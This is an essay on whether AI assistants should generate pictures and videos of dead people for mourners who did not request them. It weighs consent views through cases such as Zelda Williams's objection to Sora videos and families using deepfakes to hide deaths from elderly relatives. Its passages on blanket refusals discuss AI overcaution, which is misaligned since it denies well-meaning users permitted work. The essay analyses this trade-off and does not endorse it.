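# Should AI Assistants Make Pictures of Someone Else's Dead Relatives?

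## Who asks, who is shown and who receives the picture

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini make pictures, and increasingly short videos, from a typed description or an uploaded photograph. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the company's tools alone make 4 billion images a week. Some of these pictures show people who have died, and some of those are meant for a mourner other than the person who requested them. They may be surprise gifts, fan tributes, political jibes or, occasionally, deliberate attempts to hurt. People disagree about when an assistant should help. Some think it should help unless the requester means to hurt someone, others think the mourner should agree first, and others think the dead person should have given permission while alive.

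One widely reported complaint about such pictures came from Zelda Williams, a film director and the daughter of the comedian Robin Williams, who died by suicide in August 2014. On 6 October 2025 she wrote on Instagram, "Please, just stop sending me AI videos of Dad." Six days earlier, OpenAI had released Sora 2, a generator of ten-second videos, and clips of dead celebrities had already spread widely on social networks. *Zelda Williams says ‘stop sending me AI videos of Dad’* (Smith, 2025) gives the fullest text of the post, which addressed two sorts of sender. To those who imagined she would be pleased, she wrote, "Stop believing I wanna see it or that I'll understand". She told the trolls that she had "seen way worse" and would "restrict and move on". She then appealed to anyone with "any decency" to stop "doing this to him and to me".

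Most of the post concerns people who probably thought they were being kind, and TheWrap's *Robin Williams' Daughter Begs Fans to Stop Sending Her AI Videos* likewise presents it as a plea to fans. Instagram lets users limit what a hostile account can do, so she had a way to deal with trolls, but she could only ask admirers to stop.

She was also making two complaints. She did not want to see the videos herself, and she objected to them on her father's behalf. The videos were "NOT what he'd want", she wrote, and in 2023, during the Hollywood actors' strike, she had objected to people training models to re-create "actors who cannot consent, like Dad". Asking her beforehand would have met the first complaint, but it is much less clear that it would have met the second.

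This testimony comes from one celebrity's daughter, whom any stranger can reach, so we can't infer from it how a bride would take a single picture from a close friend. She is not alone, though. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* reports that Kelly Carlin-McCall, the daughter of the comedian George Carlin, was getting daily emails about AI videos of her father and called the effort to fight them "overwhelming, and depressing". OpenAI's answer at the time dealt with what the estates of the recently dead could ask of it, not with the messages a daughter receives.

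In September 2026 another AI video circulated, in which Robin Williams appeared to talk about conspiracies. Its maker seems to have wanted to persuade the public, but people showed it to his daughter Zelda, who replied, "let him rest" (Martinez, *Robin Williams' Daughter Zelda Calls Out Another AI Video of Actor*). She does not object to pictures of her father as such. A month earlier, she and her brothers had revived his dormant Instagram account and begun posting authentic clips and photographs, which she told followers was a way "to fight back against rampant AI abuse of his voice and likeness" (ABC News, *Why Robin Williams' kids revived his Instagram account*, 2026). She conceded that seeing the account active again might be "triggering" for some fans (Country News, *Williams Instagram page revived to fight AI abuse*), so even real photographs posted by his children can catch people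 unprepared.

### Requester, depicted person, mourner

The requester is the person who asks the assistant for the picture, and the depicted person is the dead person shown in it. The mourner is the bereaved person who will receive the picture or at whom the requester aims it.

Researchers have drawn similar lines for griefbots, which are chatbots that talk like a particular dead person. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, in work on how to build such bots responsibly, distinguish the data donor, the data recipient and the "service interactant". Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Beloved Afterlives*, credit them with no longer "treating 'the user' as one role". Morris and Brubaker (2024), in *Generative Ghosts*, prefer the words *deceased* and *bereaved* because these emphasize the relationship. They also distinguish bots created by the person represented from those created by a third party, who might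 be a relative, a friend, an employer or a stranger. These distinctions fit a chatbot that a mourner talks to better than they fit a picture made for somebody else, because the requester uses the assistant and the mourner may never do so.

Joshua Barbeau used a service called Project December to build a chatbot of his dead partner. He decided to begin, and he could stop when he liked. A widow who asks an assistant for a picture of her husband is in much the same position. She chooses the photograph and the evening, sees the drafts, throws away the ones that look wrong, and can stop if it turns out to be a mistake. When a friend requests the picture for her, the friend makes all those choices, and she sees only the result, at a moment she did not pick. If it goes badly, the shock falls on her, though the friend has lost only a few minutes.

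The friend also knows less than the widow does. He may not know that she put the photographs away last month, or that the suit he has chosen is the one she buried her husband in. The assistant has even less information, because it has only the friend's account of her.

It can still be acceptable to give such a picture to someone who hasn't asked for it. People don't ask for surprise presents either, and that is part of what makes them valuable. But a widow who is shown a picture of her dead husband will feel most of its effect as soon as she sees it. If she didn't want it, putting it in a drawer won't help as much as it would with an unwanted scarf.

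The mourner also has little recourse against the toolmaker, with whom she has no account. Shi and DiFranzo audited the public pages of 93 systems, most of them memorial services for people or pets. They found that 82 gave little or no information on how an affected person could object or seek redress. Some of these companies may have unadvertised procedures, but an outsider would have trouble finding them.

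The roles can overlap, since the person making the request is often grieving too. After her best friend, Roman, died in an accident, the engineer Eugenia Kuyda trained a chatbot on his text messages and released it publicly on app stores. Morris and Brubaker note that his friends and family had mixed reactions. Kuyda's grief was as real as theirs, but she made the decision to release the chatbot, and they had to live with a public version of Roman that they had not asked for.

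### What the tools can make

Pictures of the dead differ in how much they add to the record of a life. *Restoration* adds the least, because it repairs, sharpens or colours a real photograph without adding events to it. For example, the requester uploads a scan of a torn photograph and asks the assistant to mend it. The model generates an image that fits both the scan and the instruction, filling the missing strip with whatever its training makes likely. Google treats restoration as an everyday use, and its *4 tips for using Nano Banana to create amazing images* recommends the image model for restoring and colouring old photographs.

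Repairing a photograph "without adding" to it is harder than it sounds. PhotoWorkout's *We Ran OpenAI's New Image Model on Real Photos* tested the model that OpenAI released in September 2026 and found that it regenerates the whole image instead of editing individual pixels. Such a model redraws even the undamaged half of a face, which a human retoucher would leave alone, and how faithfully it does so varies by model. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) advertises better preservation of the people in reference photographs, and early testing for Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) supported that claim. Small errors still matter when the viewer knows the face. Google's *Image editing in Gemini just got a major upgrade* acknowledges that a likeness of a familiar person feels wrong when it is "close but not quite the same". When the picture is a gift, the requester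 approves the likeness, and he may have known the dead man far less well than the widow who receives it.

*Animation* sets a real photograph in motion. The requester uploads a portrait and asks for a smile or a turn of the head, and the system generates a series of frames that start from the still. OpenAI added short animations like these to ChatGPT in November 2026, and Google's *Nano Banana 2.1* page also offers them. The face comes from the photograph, but the system has to invent the movement. A still doesn't record how the person smiled, so the system generates a smile that would suit a similar face.

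An *invented scene* shows the dead person doing, saying or attending something that never happened. For a private person, the usual method is to combine photographs. To add a dead father to a wedding picture, for example, the requester uploads the picture and an old snapshot of him and types where he should stand. The model then draws a single image with consistent light and scale. The requester doesn't always have to find a snapshot. According to heise online's *Google Photos & Nano Banana 2*, users who give Google access to their photo collection can generate images of people close to them from it. For a famous person, a name may be enough, because the training data contain many pictures of that person. Sora 2's first users made videos of the dead rappers Tupac Shakur and the Notorious B.I.G. wrestling in a cage.

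*Invented speech* is a kind of invented scene in which the dead person says words he never said. A video model can generate face, lips and voice together from a typed script, or a separate voice model can read the script aloud, using old recordings to imitate the voice. Software can also make the dead talk without inventing anything. The futurist Ray Kurzweil built a chatbot of his father, Fred, that answers only in exact quotations from letters and other papers Fred left behind. Shi and DiFranzo draw the same distinction when they ask whether the output can be traced back to what the person supplied, which is impossible with a newly written script.

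Speech deserves its own category because it attributes an opinion or a feeling to the dead person, whereas a composite wedding photograph puts him in a place where he was not. People also use re-created speech for purposes other than comfort. In early 2024, as Morris and Brubaker recount, American gun-control activists re-created the voices of people who had died by gun violence to plead with legislators. The conspiracy video of Robin Williams similarly used his standing to support an argument. His daughter attacked it for this, asking who is manipulating the public if you need a dead man to make your case more convincing.

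Labels help with only part of this problem. Google puts a visible mark and an invisible watermark, SynthID, on the images that Gemini makes, which should make it harder to pass them off as real. But Zelda Williams objected to the videos of her father even though she knew they were artificial.

### Three terms from the study of grief

A *continuing bond* is the inner relationship that a bereaved person keeps with someone who has died, for instance by talking to a late husband or sensing him nearby. *Lived experiences and coping mechanisms of parents following stillbirth* summarises the theory behind the term, by Klass, Silverman and Nickman, which holds that healthy grieving does not require detachment and that the relationship continues in a changed form. Whether new pictures support or disturb such a bond is a separate, empirical question.

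Prolonged grief disorder is a diagnosis for intense, disabling grief that lasts well beyond what is usual in the person's culture. *When the body speaks of loss* gives the minimum duration as six months under the World Health Organization's classification and twelve under the American psychiatric manual. It lists severe longing for the dead person or constant preoccupation with them among the symptoms. It reports that 3 to 10 per cent of bereaved adults are affected, while *Associated Comorbidities and Clinical Features of Prolonged Grief Disorder Diagnosis* cites recent pooled estimates of 10 to 15 per cent.

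An *unrequested reminder* is something that reminds a mourner of the loss without her having chosen it. In *Relatives’ grief at three moments after death of a loved one*, a study of deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic, a widower described how happening to see a television item could throw him back a year. A photograph that a widow chooses to look at in an album can be an unrequested reminder when she finds it in her messages.

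### Four requests

Suppose that an assistant receives the following requests, each from a different person.

A bride's friend uploads one of her wedding photographs and a snapshot of the bride's father, who died before the wedding, and asks the assistant to add him to the group as a surprise for her. The friend means well, but the scene never happened, and asking the bride first would spoil the surprise.

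(b) **The torn portrait.** A grandson uploads a damaged portrait of his grandmother's late husband and asks the assistant to restore it for her. The restoration doesn't invent an event in the dead man's life, and the grandmother very likely knows the photograph already.

(c) **The singer's message.** A fan asks for a video in which a dead singer tells his parents that he is at peace, and plans to send it to them. The fan doesn't know the family, and the video would present the words as the singer's own account of his state of mind after his death.

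(d) **The mocking caption.** A user uploads a photograph of a former colleague's dead child and asks for a picture of the child with a caption that mocks the loss. Unlike in the other cases, the user wants the picture because it will hurt someone.

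## The view that an assistant should help unless the picture is meant to hurt

The most permissive of the three views is that an assistant should treat a picture of a dead person much like any other picture. It should add the bride's father to the wedding photograph and repair the grandmother's portrait, because the people asking mean well. It should refuse to caption the photograph of the dead child, because that user wants to hurt a parent. On this view, nobody has to ask the mourner first or work out what the dead person would have wanted.

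### Pictures of the dead before AI

In 1835, the painter Ambrose Andrews made a group portrait of the children of Nathan Starr, of Middletown, Connecticut, shortly after the youngest son, Edward, had died. The Met's *The Children of Nathan Starr* describes Edward standing at the centre with a stick in his hand while the children play shuttlecock at home. Andrews invented the scene for much the same reason that a friend might want to add a dead father to a wedding picture.

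The New Republic's *The Strange Art of the Posthumous Portrait* describes American artists, many of them self-taught, who made their living between the 1810s and the 1860s by painting the dead. Some worked from the corpse. Others, as the curator Stacy Hollander explains in an article for Incollect, had only older likenesses, or a verbal description and the faces of relatives, and had to imagine the rest. Photography reached America in 1839 and soon made memorial pictures affordable for poorer families. Photographers posed some of the dead as if asleep and others as if awake, and in 1873 one photographer recommended opening the eyes with the handle of a teaspoon.

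Photo-painters in north-eastern Brazil made pictures even closer to today's composites. From the 1940s to the 1990s they coloured and improved family photographs to suit their customers. According to ROSEGALLERY's *Retratos Pintados*, they sometimes painted dead relatives as if alive and added absent relatives to the group.

Many of the American pictures now look clumsy or gruesome, but according to The New Republic, most families were grateful for them. Nobody expected the painter to have the dead child's permission. If it was acceptable for painters to work without it, it is hard to see why an image model doing the same job should need it.

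One possible reason is that a painted portrait cost money and took days of work, so the person who ordered one was usually a close relative, often the bereaved parent. A fan can now order a video of a stranger's father in a minute. The custom is therefore a better argument for helping the grandson and the bride's friend than for helping the fan.

Customs also differ. The Star's *Gone but not forgotten* reports that guidance from the office of the mufti for Malaysia's Federal Territory permits AI images of the dead only for honourable purposes. The images must not be immodest or humiliating, or show the entire body. The office advises against reanimating the dead at all. An assistant with users all over the world can't assume that every widow's culture welcomes such pictures.

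### The argument

The argument starts from the motives of the people who ask for these pictures. Most of them presumably want to please or console somebody, and few want to hurt anyone. Zelda Williams's post provides some evidence for this. Although she also had to deal with trolls, she spent most of the post on people who thought she would be pleased.

Unlike the assistant, the requester also tends to know the mourner. The journalist Megan Roantree, who lost her father and her best friend when she was a teenager, recalls in *Are 'AI Griefbots' the future of processing loss* that she regularly joked with her partner about how appalled she would be if he surprised her with a hologram of her father or friend. So he knows not to do it, even though nobody formally asked her. He may also know that she is delighted when someone finds a real photograph of her father that she hasn't seen. An assistant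 that overruled him would be putting a general worry about bereaved people ahead of what he has learned from years of living with her.

Refusing can also hurt well-meaning users. A friend who has spent an evening looking for the right snapshot, and then reads that such pictures can distress the bereaved, will probably feel accused. The friend can't clear it up either, because the assistant can't check the answer. If the assistant refuses everyone to stop a few cruel users, most of the people it turns away have done nothing wrong, while a determined attacker can go to another tool.

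Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour at OpenAI, made a general case of this kind when the company released a new image generator in March 2025. Jang's post, *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, described a shift from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world harm. Jang observed that broad restrictions "always feel safest (and easiest!)". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) said that another of the post's points resonated with him, that AI lab employees "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create.

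Jang's post concerns image generation in general, but its point about restrictions also applies to grief. A company will hear about a picture that made a widow cry, but not about one she would have loved that a friend gave up on making, so refusals seem less harmful than they are. There is a little evidence of that harm. *Moderation at the Crossroads*, from the UChicago Data Science Institute, describes a study of users' discussions of moderation in generative tools, which found that technical limits and opaque rules had hampered people's creativity and sense of agency. Part of that complaint is about opacity, though, and a refusal with a clear reason might do less harm.

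Defenders of the view can add that the mourner keeps some control. She can delete the file or put the print away, and she can tell the friend never to do it again.

Making a picture is also a way of remembering someone, and the mourner isn't the only person with a claim to do that. The bride's friend may have loved the bride's father too. *Do the dead have free expression?* (2025), from the free-speech campaign group Index on Censorship, puts keepsakes and pictures alongside speaking the names of the dead and telling their stories. We don't let a widow decide who may write an obituary of her husband or sing a song about him, so it would be strange to let her veto drawings of him.

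This argument from expression has two limits. First, Index on Censorship itself is uneasy about invented speech, because making an avatar of a dead person means "literally putting words in someone's mouth", and that person can no longer object. The argument is therefore weaker for the dead singer's message to his parents than for a wedding photograph. Second, the argument defends making a tribute much better than it defends sending it to a particular person. A fan can make a video of Robin Williams and show it to other fans without sending it to his daughter, who objected to both the making and the sending.

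### How many people want such pictures

Many people want pictures of their dead relatives. In Poland, some ask strangers in Facebook groups to "bring to life" photographs of them. Kasprzak (2026), in *AI wskrzesi ci matkę, męża i psa* (roughly, "AI will resurrect your mother, your husband and your dog"), reports that some Poles find this an unsettling curiosity, while for others it is part of mourning. The practice fits an older habit of remembrance. University of Lodz's *Digital Memories on All Saints' Day* (2025) describes more and more families colouring and animating old photographs before 1 November, when Poles traditionally visit family graves.

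Malaysia has something similar in Prompters Malaya, a Facebook group for AI enthusiasts with over 286,000 members. The Star reports that one user restored a damaged photograph of another person's late father at that person's request. The post got more than 5,000 likes, and the person who asked was happy with the result. Afiq Yahaya, who administers the group, sees no problem in colouring or animating old photographs to rekindle memories. But he tells members not to distress the dead person's family, and he takes posts down if they provoke too much backlash. He can consider a picture's effects as well as the intentions behind it because he sees how people react, which an assistant usually doesn't find out after it hands over the picture.

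The largest figures come from Deep Nostalgia, a tool that the genealogy company MyHeritage launched in late February 2021. It makes the face in an old photograph blink, turn and smile for a few seconds. MyHeritage's *50 Million Animations Created with Deep Nostalgia* (2021) reported 50 million animations after 18 days. Janna Helshtein, writing on the company's own site, puts the total at over 112 million by May 2024.

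The first 18 days averaged nearly 2.8 million animations a day, but the next three years or so averaged roughly 54,000, so much of the early demand was probably novelty. The company was also running a contest with free subscriptions for users who shared their animations. It counted animations rather than users, and one user could make dozens from photographs of people nobody alive remembers. MyHeritage's *Deep Nostalgia Goes Viral!* describes users in tears at seeing lost loved ones move, but also users in awe of ancestors they had never met, some from more than a century ago. The second group had little to grieve over. Even so, 54,000 animations a day means that many people were coming to the site to see the face in a photograph move.

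Alison Cope wanted a much more ambitious picture of her dead son for her campaign against knife crime. Joshua Ribera, a Birmingham rapper known as Depzman, was 18 when another teenager stabbed him to death in September 2013. In October 2022 Cope helped to release a video in which he appears to rap about his own killing. One performer supplied the movements and another the voice, and software added Joshua's likeness. Cope takes the video into the schools and prisons where she gives talks.

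Marketing Beat's *McCann London brings stabbed rapper back to life* says that the charity Cope founded in her son's name commissioned the video. In MediaCat's *Depzman's story*, she and the advertising agency explain that two of the agency's staff had the idea and brought it to her nearly three years before the release. She says she "immediately knew we had to go with it", and a songwriter then worked with her on the words. So the idea came from strangers, but they asked for her support before they made anything.

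Her reaction to the finished video was mixed. "I was devastated. I just sobbed and sobbed," she told ITV's *Watch how deepfake AI technology brings murdered grime artist 'back to life'* (2022). She felt as though he were there and she could reach in and bring him back. Later she thought the video was amazing, and she hoped it would achieve everything she wanted.

Document Journal contrasts Cope's video with AI videos in which murdered children narrate their own deaths in detail. TikTok accounts posted these videos without the families' agreement, and many have drawn millions of views. They are a problem for the permissive view because their makers seem to want clicks and needn't wish the parents any harm, so a rule against pictures meant to hurt would allow them. A defender could, and probably should, amend the rule to exclude requesters who plainly don't care whether they hurt anyone. But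 the assistant would then have to consider how the parents are likely to react, and avoiding that was part of the original rule's appeal.

### Wanting a picture and being sent one

The Polish users asked for their animations, and the Malaysian asked for a father's photograph to be mended. MyHeritage's customers uploaded their own pictures. Cope agreed at the start and worked on the song. In the 19th century, parents sent for the photographer. These cases are good evidence that many mourners want pictures of their dead, but we can't learn much from them about whether mourners want such pictures from other people unasked. A stranger did the technical work in the Polish groups, but the person who wanted the picture had chosen the photograph and the moment, whereas the bride has chosen neither.

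Some people have received a picture they didn't request. The best-known case is the hologram that the rapper Kanye West gave his then wife, Kim Kardashian, for her 40th birthday in 2020. It showed her father, Robert, who had died in 2003, joking, dancing and telling her that he watched over her. *Kanye West gives Kim Kardashian birthday hologram of dead father* quotes her calling it "the most thoughtful gift of a lifetime". NZ Herald called the present "creepy" but also quoted Kardashian on how much it had meant to her siblings and mother. The newspaper's distaste shouldn't count for much against that. However, her father had been dead for 17 years, and she was thanking her husband in public. The hologram also called West "the most, most, most, most, most genius man in the whole world", which suggests that he wasn't thinking only of her feelings.

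Muhd Redwan Adman, a Malaysian photographer, had one good photograph of his father, who had died ten years earlier. He turned it into a five-second clip of his father walking out of a kitchen and showed it to his mother. He told The Star that she was stunned and said it was like seeing her husband again. He said that the clip had soothed some of the family's longing, but that it was overwhelming and "perhaps, once was enough". In Arizona, Chris Pelkey's sister made an AI video of him for the sentencing of the man who had shot him. OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses his killer in court* (2025) reports that the video gave her teenage son a chance to hear his uncle say goodbye and gave her the strength to look at photographs of her brother again.

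An older example is harder to classify. In 1824 Elizabeth Negus thanked her brother-in-law, the artist Nathan Negus, for a portrait of her dead husband. "It is a pleasure & a pain for me to look at it," she wrote, in a letter Hollander quotes. Her thanks don't show whether she had asked for it.

So pictures that the mourner didn't ask for can go well. In each of these cases the maker was close family, and most had lost the same person. The two daughters who complained about AI videos, Zelda Williams and Kelly Carlin-McCall, were getting them from strangers. A handful of stories can't establish a pattern, and we know about the happy ones mainly from the givers or from public thanks. A mother who disliked her son's present would have little reason to tell a newspaper. But the difference is what we would expect if the argument about knowing the mourner is right, and it means that the argument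 supports a fan making a picture much less than it supports a son.

A little arithmetic shows where the permissive case is weakest. Let *p* be the chance that the mourner will be glad of the picture, *g* the good it does her if she is, *h* the harm if she isn't, and *c* the cost to the requester of a refusal. If only these things matter, the assistant should help when

*p* × *g* + *c* > (1 − *p*) × *h*, which is the same as *p* > (*h* − *c*) / (*g* + *h*).

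Suppose that an unwelcome picture does four times as much harm as a welcome one does good, and that a refusal does half as much harm as a welcome picture does good (*g* = 1, *h* = 4, *c* = 0.5). The assistant should then help if the chance of a welcome is above 70 per cent. If refusing did no harm, the threshold would be 80 per cent, so the harm of refusing matters but doesn't decide the question alone. These numbers are made up, and the threshold would be much lower if an unwelcome picture did less harm. The formula doesn't include the share of requesters who mean well, which could be 99 per cent even if only half of the mourners were glad of the picture. Good intentions make a welcome more likely, but the argument needs an estimate of how much more likely, and we can't get one from the examples of people who asked for their own pictures.

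Someone who thinks the decision belongs to the friend asking for the picture may say the assistant shouldn't try to predict how the mourner will react, just as a stationer doesn't predict how a widow will take a card before selling it. That position is reasonable for most things people make, but it is harder to defend here because the friend decides while the mourner bears most of the risk.

That risk remains even though she can put the picture away, because she will already have seen it. She also can't put away a copy that the friend has posted online.

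### Gifts and condolences are risky too

Defenders reply, reasonably, that kindness to the bereaved always carries this risk. A letter of condolence can arrive on the first morning that a widow hasn't cried. A friend who mentions her husband at dinner may comfort her or ruin the evening, and can't know which beforehand. If everyone waited for permission, many mourners would hear nothing from anyone, and that can hurt much more than a clumsy letter. We generally forgive the clumsy letter because we can see what the writer meant.

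Asking mourners first wouldn't remove the risk either. Cope had agreed to the video and had been in touch with its makers for almost three years, but she still sobbed when they played it to her. Pelkey's sister made her own video and hadn't realised how deeply it would affect her. If mourners can't predict their own reactions, their agreement is a less reliable safeguard than it seems.

I find this reply persuasive for restored photographs and for gifts within a close family. It is weaker for videos and invented scenes, which can make a widow feel for a moment that her husband is in the room, as a condolence letter doesn't. She can also guess what a letter is from the handwriting on the envelope and leave it until the evening, whereas a video may start playing as soon as she opens her messages.

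The painter Charles Willson Peale gave viewers that moment of choice. In 1772 he painted his infant daughter Margaret, who had died of smallpox, and he later added his wife weeping over her. When he advertised the picture in 1782 as a feature of his new painting room, he hung it behind a curtain. Philadelphia Museum of Art's *Mrs. Peale Lamenting the Death of Her Child* records the note he pinned there, which asked visitors to consider "whether you will afflict a Mother or Father" who had lost a child. The bride's friend could do much the same by handing her a closed envelope and telling her that a picture of her father is inside. An assistant could make the picture and suggest this to the friend. The bride would lose a little of the surprise, but she could open the envelope after the wedding or leave it shut.

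## The view that the mourner should agree first

A sealed envelope would let the bride choose when to look at the picture, but her friend would still have decided alone that she should get one. People who hold the second view think she should be asked first. They think an assistant should make a picture of a dead person for a mourner only if the mourner has agreed to receive it, however kind the requester is and however well he knows her.

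### The principle of mutual consent

In *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (2024), the Cambridge researchers Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska make a detailed case for asking the mourner first, though they are writing about griefbots. They separate three roles. The data donor is the person whose messages and recordings go into the bot, with or without their permission. The data recipient holds that material after the death, for instance because the dead person sent it to them. The service interactant is the person meant to talk to the bot. A granddaughter who uploads her grandmother's voice messages to chat with the resulting bot is both recipient and interactant. But a recipient can also make a bot for somebody else, and a donor can make one for people who don't know about it.

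Under their principle of mutual consent, both the donor and the interactant should agree. Other scholars had already written a lot about the donor's consent, so the authors invented a story to show why the interactant's consent matters too.

Henry, who is 67 and in palliative care, secretly builds a bot of himself with an imaginary service called Stay. He wants his grandchildren to get to know him and his grown children, Rebecca and Simon, to be able to say farewell. A few days after the funeral, Rebecca and Simon both receive an email with a link to the bot. Rebecca tries it and finds it comforting. Simon feels uneasy and ignores the link, so the service sends him repeated reminders, including emails written by the bot. Eventually the daily conversations exhaust Rebecca, but she feels guilty about stopping because her father wanted her to have them. She talks to a therapist and to Simon,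 then asks the company to switch the bot off. The company refuses because Henry paid for twenty years in advance and its contract is with him.

Nowaczyk-Basińska told Science News, in *Should we use AI to resurrect digital ‘ghosts’ of the dead?*, that "secretly" was a very important word in this story. She said the children should have had the right to decide whether to grieve in this way. In a University of Cambridge statement, she described such a bot as a "farewell gift" that may reach people who aren't prepared for it.

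Henry wanted the bot, supplied the material and paid the bill, so nobody could complain on his behalf. The scenario therefore shows that a dead person's permission can't stand in for the mourner's. It also somewhat weakens the case for the permissive view, which relies on the judgment of people who know the mourner well. Henry had known his children all their lives, and he was wrong about Simon from the start and about Rebecca within months. Simon is invented, however, and design fiction, the method used here, can show how a product might hurt someone but not how often it would.

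### From a chatbot to a single picture

Much of what goes wrong in the story could only happen with a chatbot. A wedding picture doesn't send reminders, and nobody has to break a contract to get rid of it. It also can't reply, so the bride is unlikely to exhaust herself talking to it every day. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska want services to offer users a dignified way to stop using them, but this matters much less for a picture.

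But their rule about the first encounter matters at least as much. They think a company should get the interactant's explicit consent before introducing them to a re-creation. Simon's first email contained only a link. He could ignore it and never talk to the bot, and if the company had stopped there, he would have lost very little. The bride, however, would see a picture in a message before she could decline it.

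This suggests that her agreement matters more for seeing the picture than for making it. A file that stays on the friend's computer does her no harm, and he can delete it if she says no. But this won't satisfy a mourner who objects to such pictures existing at all, as Zelda Williams did, and it doesn't apply to pictures that the requester means to publish.

An assistant, however, is involved only while the picture is being made. The company in the story had the children's addresses and could have asked them, but the assistant can't reach the bride. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska faced a similar problem with the donor's consent. They rejected a ban on re-creating relatives and friends, partly because a service would find it hard to verify that the dead person had agreed. Instead, they want services to ask the person building the bot questions, such as whether the dead person ever talked about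 how they would like to be remembered. An assistant could ask the friend a similar question about the bride. He could lie, but if he hasn't thought about it, the question might prompt him to.

### A dead singer's message to his parents

Qiao Renliang, a Chinese singer and actor, took his own life in 2016, at 29. He was his parents' only son. By March 2024 a video was circulating in which a digital version of him told his fans and his parents that he was "not really gone" and had retired to live a peaceful life. South China Morning Post's *Father of dead China singer blasts blogger’s digital version of late son* explains that the video's maker had cloned Qiao's voice and matched his lips to speech generated from text. On 16 March his father, Qiao Kangqiang, said that the maker had never obtained the family's consent. He wanted all AI videos of his son removed from the internet because they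 were "rubbing salt into his wound".

The parents run a public account on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, where they post videos of their life and promote the skincare brand their son founded. A fan who followed the account might easily have supposed that they would welcome a tribute. The maker could also have messaged them there and asked.

A day later Jiang Qiulian, whose daughter had been murdered while studying in Japan, also protested. She said the people making these videos didn't know the dead or their relationships with their families, and had no right to make them.

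On the day the father spoke, the maker of the Qiao video removed all the AI videos of celebrities from their Douyin account and promised not to post any more. That was still much less than the father had asked for, since several other accounts were using dead celebrities to advertise the same kind of service. The family of the actor Godfrey Gao also had to demand removal, according to OECD's *Unauthorized AI 'Resurrection' of Deceased Celebrities Sparks Legal and Ethical Backlash* (2024). The maker of the Qiao video kept offering to "resurrect" customers' own relatives for 588 yuan, or about $83, a video. Meanwhile, the father's appeal became the top subject on the social network Weibo, with 220 million views, which publicized the videos he wanted removed.

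Removal later is therefore a poor substitute for asking first, even when the maker cooperates the same day. Asking is practical for fans, too. Sixth Tone's *Grieving in the Age of AI* reports that fan clubs of two late singers, Leslie Cheung and Coco Lee, approached the firm Super Brain about digital versions of their idols, and that its founder, Zhang Zewei, was seeking authorisation. Zhang also asks people who want to re-create a relative for documents proving the relationship.

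### When asking would reveal the death

Some of Zhang's other work can't meet the principle. Families come to him to keep an old or very young relative from learning that somebody has died. Nobody can ask a mother whether she would like an imitation of her son without telling her that he is dead.

One such client was a man from Nanjing surnamed Yang, whose uncle died unexpectedly while working away from home. The family hid the death from Yang's ailing 90-year-old grandmother. Yang paid just over 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) for three video calls in which Zhang wore the uncle's face. He told Zhang to say hello and keep it short, since a long talk might make her suspicious. Yang's mother and the other relatives stayed away because they were afraid of breaking down. Yang told Sixth Tone that his grandmother noticed nothing.

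The best-known case comes from Shandong. According to the Chinese broadcaster CGTN (2026), an 80-year-old woman with a heart condition had regular video calls with her only son, who she believed had moved to another province for work. He had died in a car accident more than a year before. Zhang played him, using software that recreated his face and voice from the family's pictures and recordings. When she asked when he was coming home, Zhang, as the son, promised to come back and look after her. The family wanted her to "enjoy her later years in peace". She has since died. The story circulated again in 2026, and Yan, in *China family creates AI clone to comfort elderly mum*, dated the accident to the previous year, but CGTN traces Zhang's video about the case to July 2023.

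A man surnamed Sun, from Liaoning, made a deepfake video of his dead father himself. His father had died of a rare cancer, and the family told Sun's 91-year-old grandmother, who had serious heart trouble, that her son was in a Beijing hospital. South China Morning Post's *China man uses deepfake technology to disguise himself as late father* describes how she kept asking to see him. Sun told her that the hospital didn't allow phones and that he would go to Beijing and film his father for her. He then put his father's face over his own, imitated his voice and told her that the doctors couldn't cure the disease but had it under control. She has poor eyesight, and she believed him. Sorting through the old photographs, which he had been avoiding, also became Sun's way of saying goodbye.

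Zhang has called the Shandong likeness a "well-intentioned lie" and told AFP that his firm always works with the family's consent, according to The Vibes. But the relatives who consented were the ones who had ordered the deception. Pinugu points out in *Artificial goodbyes* that neither the son nor the mother had agreed to anything.

These families are easy to sympathise with. People hid deaths from frail parents long before AI, and some Chinese parents hide them from children who are about to sit university entrance exams. The software lets the lie last longer. Without it, a family that says a man is in hospital will run out of excuses when his mother insists on seeing him, and somebody may have to tell her. Sun's video got his family past that point, but it also committed them to a story about a sick man who would eventually have to get better or die.

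A woman who thinks her son is alive isn't grieving for him, so the likeness can't hurt her as an unrequested reminder of his death. The argument for consent still applies, probably with more force. Stay took away Simon's chance to choose how he mourned, whereas the mother in Shandong couldn't mourn at all, visit the grave, or let anyone console her. If the news really would have killed her, most people would forgive the lie. But the reports describe that risk only as the families' fear and mention no medical advice.

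One commenter on Sun's story thought that the grandmother might have known the truth better than anyone and simply needed some comfort. That is possible, but nobody could check without revealing the secret, and it is very convenient for a family to believe. Something she had said earlier would be better evidence. Some old people tell their children that they would rather not hear bad news, but it is hard to read that wish for silence as agreement to a film of a dead son talking about his treatment.

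Draft Chinese rules on humanlike AI services would have banned providers from simulating elderly users' relatives (Mayer Brown, 2026). The final rules, summarised in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), took effect on 15 July 2026. For elderly users, they require only guidance, safety warnings and prompt help. They bar virtual family members for minors, which is relevant to Nowaczyk-Basińska's worry that adults will use re-creations to hide a parent's death from a child. They also require providers to tell users that they are dealing with AI. But the rules apply only to services that offer ongoing emotional interaction, so a single picture falls outside them, and Sun's video probably would too. Disclosure to the user wouldn't have helped in Sun's case anyway, because he was the one using the face-swapping software and already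 knew that his father wasn't in Beijing.

### What asking costs

In the ordinary case, where the mourner knows about the death, the obvious drawback of asking first is that it spoils the surprise. If a friend asks the bride in March whether she would like her father in a wedding photograph, the picture can't surprise her in June. This is a serious objection in the case of the torn portrait. Much of the grandmother's pleasure will come from unwrapping a familiar photograph and finding it mended, so it would be officious of an assistant to insist on her agreement.

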